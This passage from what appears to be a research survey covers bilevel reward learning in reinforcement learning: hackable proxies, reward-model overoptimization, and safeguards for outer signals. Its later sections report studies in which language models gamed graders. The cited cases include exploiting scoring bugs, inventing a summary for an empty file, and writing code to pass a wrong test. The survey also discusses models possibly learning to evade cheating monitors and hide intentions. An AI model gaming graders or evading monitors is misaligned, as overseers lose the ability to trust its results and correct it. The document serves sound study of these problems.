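| PARL | How well the reward predicts labels on the policy's own clips | Simulated teachers | After each round of policy updates | New clips, but the reward is also fitted to them | Large: predictable behavior can score well |
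| GERS | Average return in 25 validation environments | Whoever runs those environments | For 60 policies per generation | Yes | Small, if real conditions are similar |
| DERL | Success rate on held-out tasks | A program that checks results | For eight policies per outer step | Yes, but with the same checker | Small, if the checker is sound |

No person supplied the outer signal in any of these experiments. Even the preference labels came from programs with access to the true reward. The experiments therefore show what the methods can do when somebody has already written down the goal, or something close to it.

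### Why not train on the outer signal directly?

If the outer signal measures what the designer wants, the designer can train the policy on it directly, without the outer loop. Otherwise, the outer loop fits the reward to a proxy, and the original problem remains in the outer signal.

Several results support this objection. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, training directly on the validation environments achieved a higher average than the bilevel method on two of four tasks, with about a tenth of the training. Zheng and colleagues motivate LIRPG partly by tasks with no clear reward, such as satisfying people or balancing energy use against speed. But LIRPG needs an extrinsic reward for its outer loop, so it would face the same difficulty on those tasks.

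One reply is that a limited agent can do better by the designer's measure when it trains on a different reward, as the 2010 experiments showed. Sorg and colleagues claim that a changed reward still helps after the designer has chosen the best settings for the agent, such as its planning depth. They could not search for those settings, so they compared agents with and without a changed reward, using conventional settings. Some of the gain might disappear if the designer tuned the agent first. The reply also doesn't address the second half of the objection, because these experiments took the designer's reward as given.

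Another reply is that some signals are too expensive to collect, too rare or too private to train a policy on, but good enough to use in the outer loop. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) treats a robot's real-world performance as such a signal. The policy trains in a simulator, and the outer loop adjusts the simulator's physical constants or its reward to raise the real-world return. In one test, a quadcopter had to hover at a set point. The simulator started with half the true mass, and the policy trained in it made the quadcopter settle in the wrong place. Adjusting the simulator corrected this error.

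However, training the policy further in the real environment also corrected it, and the "real" environment was a second copy of the simulator. The plotted runs last about 300,000 outer iterations, and the algorithm collects new real-world data in each one, which would be hard with a physical drone. Anand and colleagues argue that adjusting a few physical constants can take fewer resources and be more stable than adjusting a large network. They present the test only as an illustration, so it doesn't show which approach would need less real-world data.

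There is reason to expect an advantage from learning a reward function when the outer signal is only a score. Naming the best of 60 candidates conveys at most about six bits (log₂ 60). That can help choose a few reward weights, but it does little to determine the thousands of weights in a policy network. The policy has to get the rest of its information from the environment it trains in.

A third reply is that people may find it easier to judge finished behavior than to score every step. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the economic idea of revealed preferences, which they describe as people often not knowing what they prefer until they compare examples. This is a good reason to ask for judgements of whole episodes, but it doesn't by itself justify an outer loop, because a designer could also give the judgement to the policy as a single reward at the end of the episode.

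The outer loop is useful if the policy learns too slowly from that single reward. DERL's results on familiar ScienceWorld tasks fit this account. Policies trained on DERL-base's formula succeeded more than twice as often as those rewarded only for success, even though the outer loop chose the formula using only success on held-out tasks.

There can be good reasons not to train on the outer signal, but they don't make the signal any more accurate. An outer loop can correct a mistake in the learned reward only if the outer signal contains information about that mistake.

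### Three actions and one label

Suppose an agent chooses once among actions A, B and C, whose true values are 1, 0 and −1. The only preference label shows that A is better than B. A learned reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C fits this label as well as the true values do, since both give A a 73% chance of being preferred to B.

With an entropy bonus at temperature 1, a policy trained on the true values picks A 67% of the time and earns 0.58 on average. A policy trained on the learned reward picks C 67% of the time and earns −0.42, which is worse than the 0 it would earn by choosing at random.

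An outer loss on the same label can't detect this. The loss is 0.31 whatever reward C has, so its derivative with respect to that reward is zero. Training might still change a neural network's reward for C as a side effect of fitting A and B, but the label provides no information about whether that reward should rise or fall.

New labels on the policy's own behavior can reveal the mistake. If the teacher compares two actions drawn independently from the policy, 45% of the pairs contain C and another action. Ten pairs will almost certainly include at least one of these, and the teacher will usually choose against C. But a less random policy produces fewer useful pairs. At temperature 0.2, the policy picks C 99.3% of the time, and only about one pair in 75 compares C with another action.

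How the outer loop uses the labels also matters. The next table gives the slope of four outer signals with respect to the reward for C, with the rewards for A and B held fixed. A negative slope means the outer loop lowers the reward for C, as it should. The teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model with the true values and chooses between two identical actions with equal probability.

| Outer signal | Slope when C has reward 2 | Slope when C has reward 3 |
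|---|---|---|
| Fit to the original label | 0 | 0 |
| Fit to fresh labels, ignoring how the policy will change | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| PARL's likelihood | −0.19 | +0.04 |
| True return | −0.39 | −0.23 |

At a reward of 3, PARL's outer loop makes the mistake worse. The learned reward confidently predicts that C will beat A and B, and the teacher keeps contradicting it. The outer loop can raise the likelihood of the teacher's labels by correcting the prediction, or by making the policy pick C even more often, so that more pairs contain only C and the contradictions become rare. From this starting point, the second effect is stronger. As in the two-action example, it disappears if the teacher skips identical pairs, but it shows that the outer signal can push the reward in the wrong direction even when the labels are fresh and truthful.

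The problem is visible at once in the true return, because an average of −0.42 is worse than random choice. This check works only because somebody has already given C a value of −1. If the program that computes the return gave C a value of 2, the outer loop would reinforce the learned reward's mistake.

### When a higher score means worse behavior

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed an exact condition for when a proxy can mislead. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward and J₂ the expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

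J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It omits the kitchen but never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

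Allowing the robot to act at random removes this safety. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, scoring 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, scoring 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score.

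They also proved that, for any finite set of policies, some less trivial pair of rewards is unhackable. An outer loop that compares eight or 60 trained policies chooses from a finite set, but nobody knows beforehand which policies it will contain, so we can't use the theorem to show that a particular game score or success rate is unhackable. The condition is also strict, because a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either one.

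*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the policy from which training starts. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward. In the three-action example, suppose the base policy picks A and B 49.5% of the time each and C 1% of the time. The learned reward has a correlation of 0.83 with the true values on this policy's behavior, but training on it lowers the average true value from 0.49 to −0.42.

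### How far a proxy can be pushed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy optimizes a proxy harder. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 series language models against the proxies. The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

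The researchers described how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. (KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are.) Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

keeping the best of n answers: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. When the policy keeps the best of n answers, the first formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at about 37% of the distance at which its gain returns to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

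Luck alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing a higher proxy score still raises the gold score on average, by the fraction

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

The same fraction relates the real lead to the measured lead in Hu and Tang's formulas. Selecting a lucky policy therefore wastes effort but doesn't make the average result worse. The average gets worse only if there is some other kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the labeled behavior.

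Models both wrote and judged these answers, so the results don't show where the peak would be with human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern without a separate reward model, in methods such as DPO that fit the language model directly to preference labels, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

A bilevel method also optimizes for the outer signal, and its outer loop can weaken the penalty that developers often add to the inner loop to keep the policy close to its starting point. Multiplying the learned reward by five has the same effect on the best policy as dividing this penalty by five. An outer loop that can change the scale of the reward can therefore cancel much of the penalty, just as it offset the entropy bonus in the two-action example by exaggerating the gap between A and B. GRPO prevents this by scaling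 rewards within each group, but the outer loop can still change the relative sizes of the terms in a reward formula.

### Models that game their graders

The outer signals for language models are often automatic graders, which recent models exploit. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. The models could identify this behavior as something users did not want, and they rejected such strategies when asked about them.

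In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, a model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the grader checks only that every answer has the right format. Models sometimes made up a summary for it. In another, one of the tests for a program expects a wrong answer, so only incorrect code can pass them all. Every frontier model they tested sometimes exploited the grader in most of the eight settings.

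They also compared four models with later versions trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The later version exploited graders more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a similar comparison from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and a version trained further with reinforcement learning used them 13.9% of the time.

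Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) estimated the length, in human working time, of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

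None of these studies used an outer loop that adjusts a reward, but a simple example shows how the same problem would affect one. Suppose one reward trains a policy that completes 70% of the held-out tasks and never fools the checker. Another trains a policy that completes only 50% but fools the checker on 60% of the rest. The second policy's measured success rate is 80%, so the outer loop selects its reward even though the policy completes fewer tasks.

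### Safeguards for the outer signal

Held-out evaluation protects mainly against overfitting and luck. Suppose an outer loop compares 128 policies, as DERL-base did in its ALFWorld search, on 1,000 held-out tasks. If the policies don't depend on earlier scores, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, guarantees with 95% probability that every measured success rate is within 6.5 percentage points of the true one. The margin for a single policy is 4.3 points, so comparing 128 adds only 2.2 points. The guarantee weakens when scores from earlier rounds shape later candidates, as they do in GERS and DERL. A final test on tasks that neither loop has used, such as the 100 test environments of GERS, avoids this problem.

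The final test also has to measure success in a different way, for example with human raters, because new tasks with the same checker can't reveal a flaw in it. NIST, the US standards agency, says that scoring functions in evaluations of AI models have to capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming by the models.

Limiting the outer updates reduces the optimization pressure on the signal. A designer can stop after fewer rounds, restrict the reward weights to a fixed range as GERS does, or keep the reward close to one that has already worked. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy acted like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at any given distance from that policy. The designer still has to know when to stop, and the outer signal can't show this because it keeps rising after the real results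 have begun to fall. Occasional checks with a better measure can help, but a check every few rounds might come too late, since Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly.

New human judgements can add information about the goal that the existing labels lack. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model four times over on the same labels did not change the gold score, while using four times as many labels improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, their reward models did hardly better than chance. That threshold is specific to their set-up, but it suggests that a handful of new labels per outer update may not be enough for a language model.

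People can also miss mistakes or be misled by them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite experiments in which language models learned to deceive human graders. A judge who sees only the finished answer may not notice that the model copied it from a hidden file, so the judge needs to see how the model reached the answer. In the three-action example, the judge would also need comparisons with actions the current policy rarely takes.

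If every safeguard is part of the outer signal, the outer loop could select for cheating that the safeguards miss. For example, if the signal subtracts points whenever a monitor detects cheating, a reward that trains undetected cheating escapes the penalty. METR raises a related worry that future models showing far fewer signs of misbehavior may have learned to evade detection. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. For the same reason, at least one check should stay outside both loops, with people acting on its results. This gives only partial protection, because people who repeatedly revise the system until it passes the check become a slow outer loop themselves.

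Fresh judgment of the policy's current behavior seems the most valuable of these safeguards, since the others mostly limit the effect of a wrong signal. But the experiments tested it least, because programs supplied all the labels.

### A reward that no longer states the goal

An engineer can read a hand-written reward and notice that it gives no penalty for breaking a vase. A reward tuned for a particular learner is harder to check this way, because it mixes the goal with corrections for that learner's weaknesses. An extreme example is the reward that penalized fish even though the designer valued fish most. One of DERL's formulas is short and readable, but it subtracts points for sensible actions in the last third of an attempt, a penalty that presumably nobody wanted for its own sake.

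In a close parallel, the outer loop in Anand and colleagues' quadcopter experiment moved the drone's simulated mass to a value that differed from the true one but still produced nearly optimal flight. The value was useful for training but was no longer a measurement of the drone's mass. Anand and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that changing only the reward can compensate for a wrong simulator. An engineer who later corrected the simulator would have to tune the reward again, because it would still compensate for the old error.

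Skalse and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may be more useful as an aid to training a policy than as a definition of the goal. On this view, the outer signal has to record the goal, and anyone who shares the learned reward should share the outer signal too. Zheng and colleagues hoped that learned rewards would carry knowledge of "what" to do from one agent to another, and some of theirs did in small tests. But a new learner may need different corrections, and people can't tell from reading the reward which parts of it express the goal.

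Anand and colleagues propose a partial remedy for simulators that could also apply to rewards. Several simulator settings often train equally good policies, and the designer can choose the one among them that best predicts the real world. With rewards, the designer would choose the one that agrees best with people's preferences. Gupta and colleagues use the same freedom in BARFI to favor rewards that give prompt feedback. But choosing by preference fails if a limited agent does well only with rewards that contradict what the designer prefers, as in the case of the fish.
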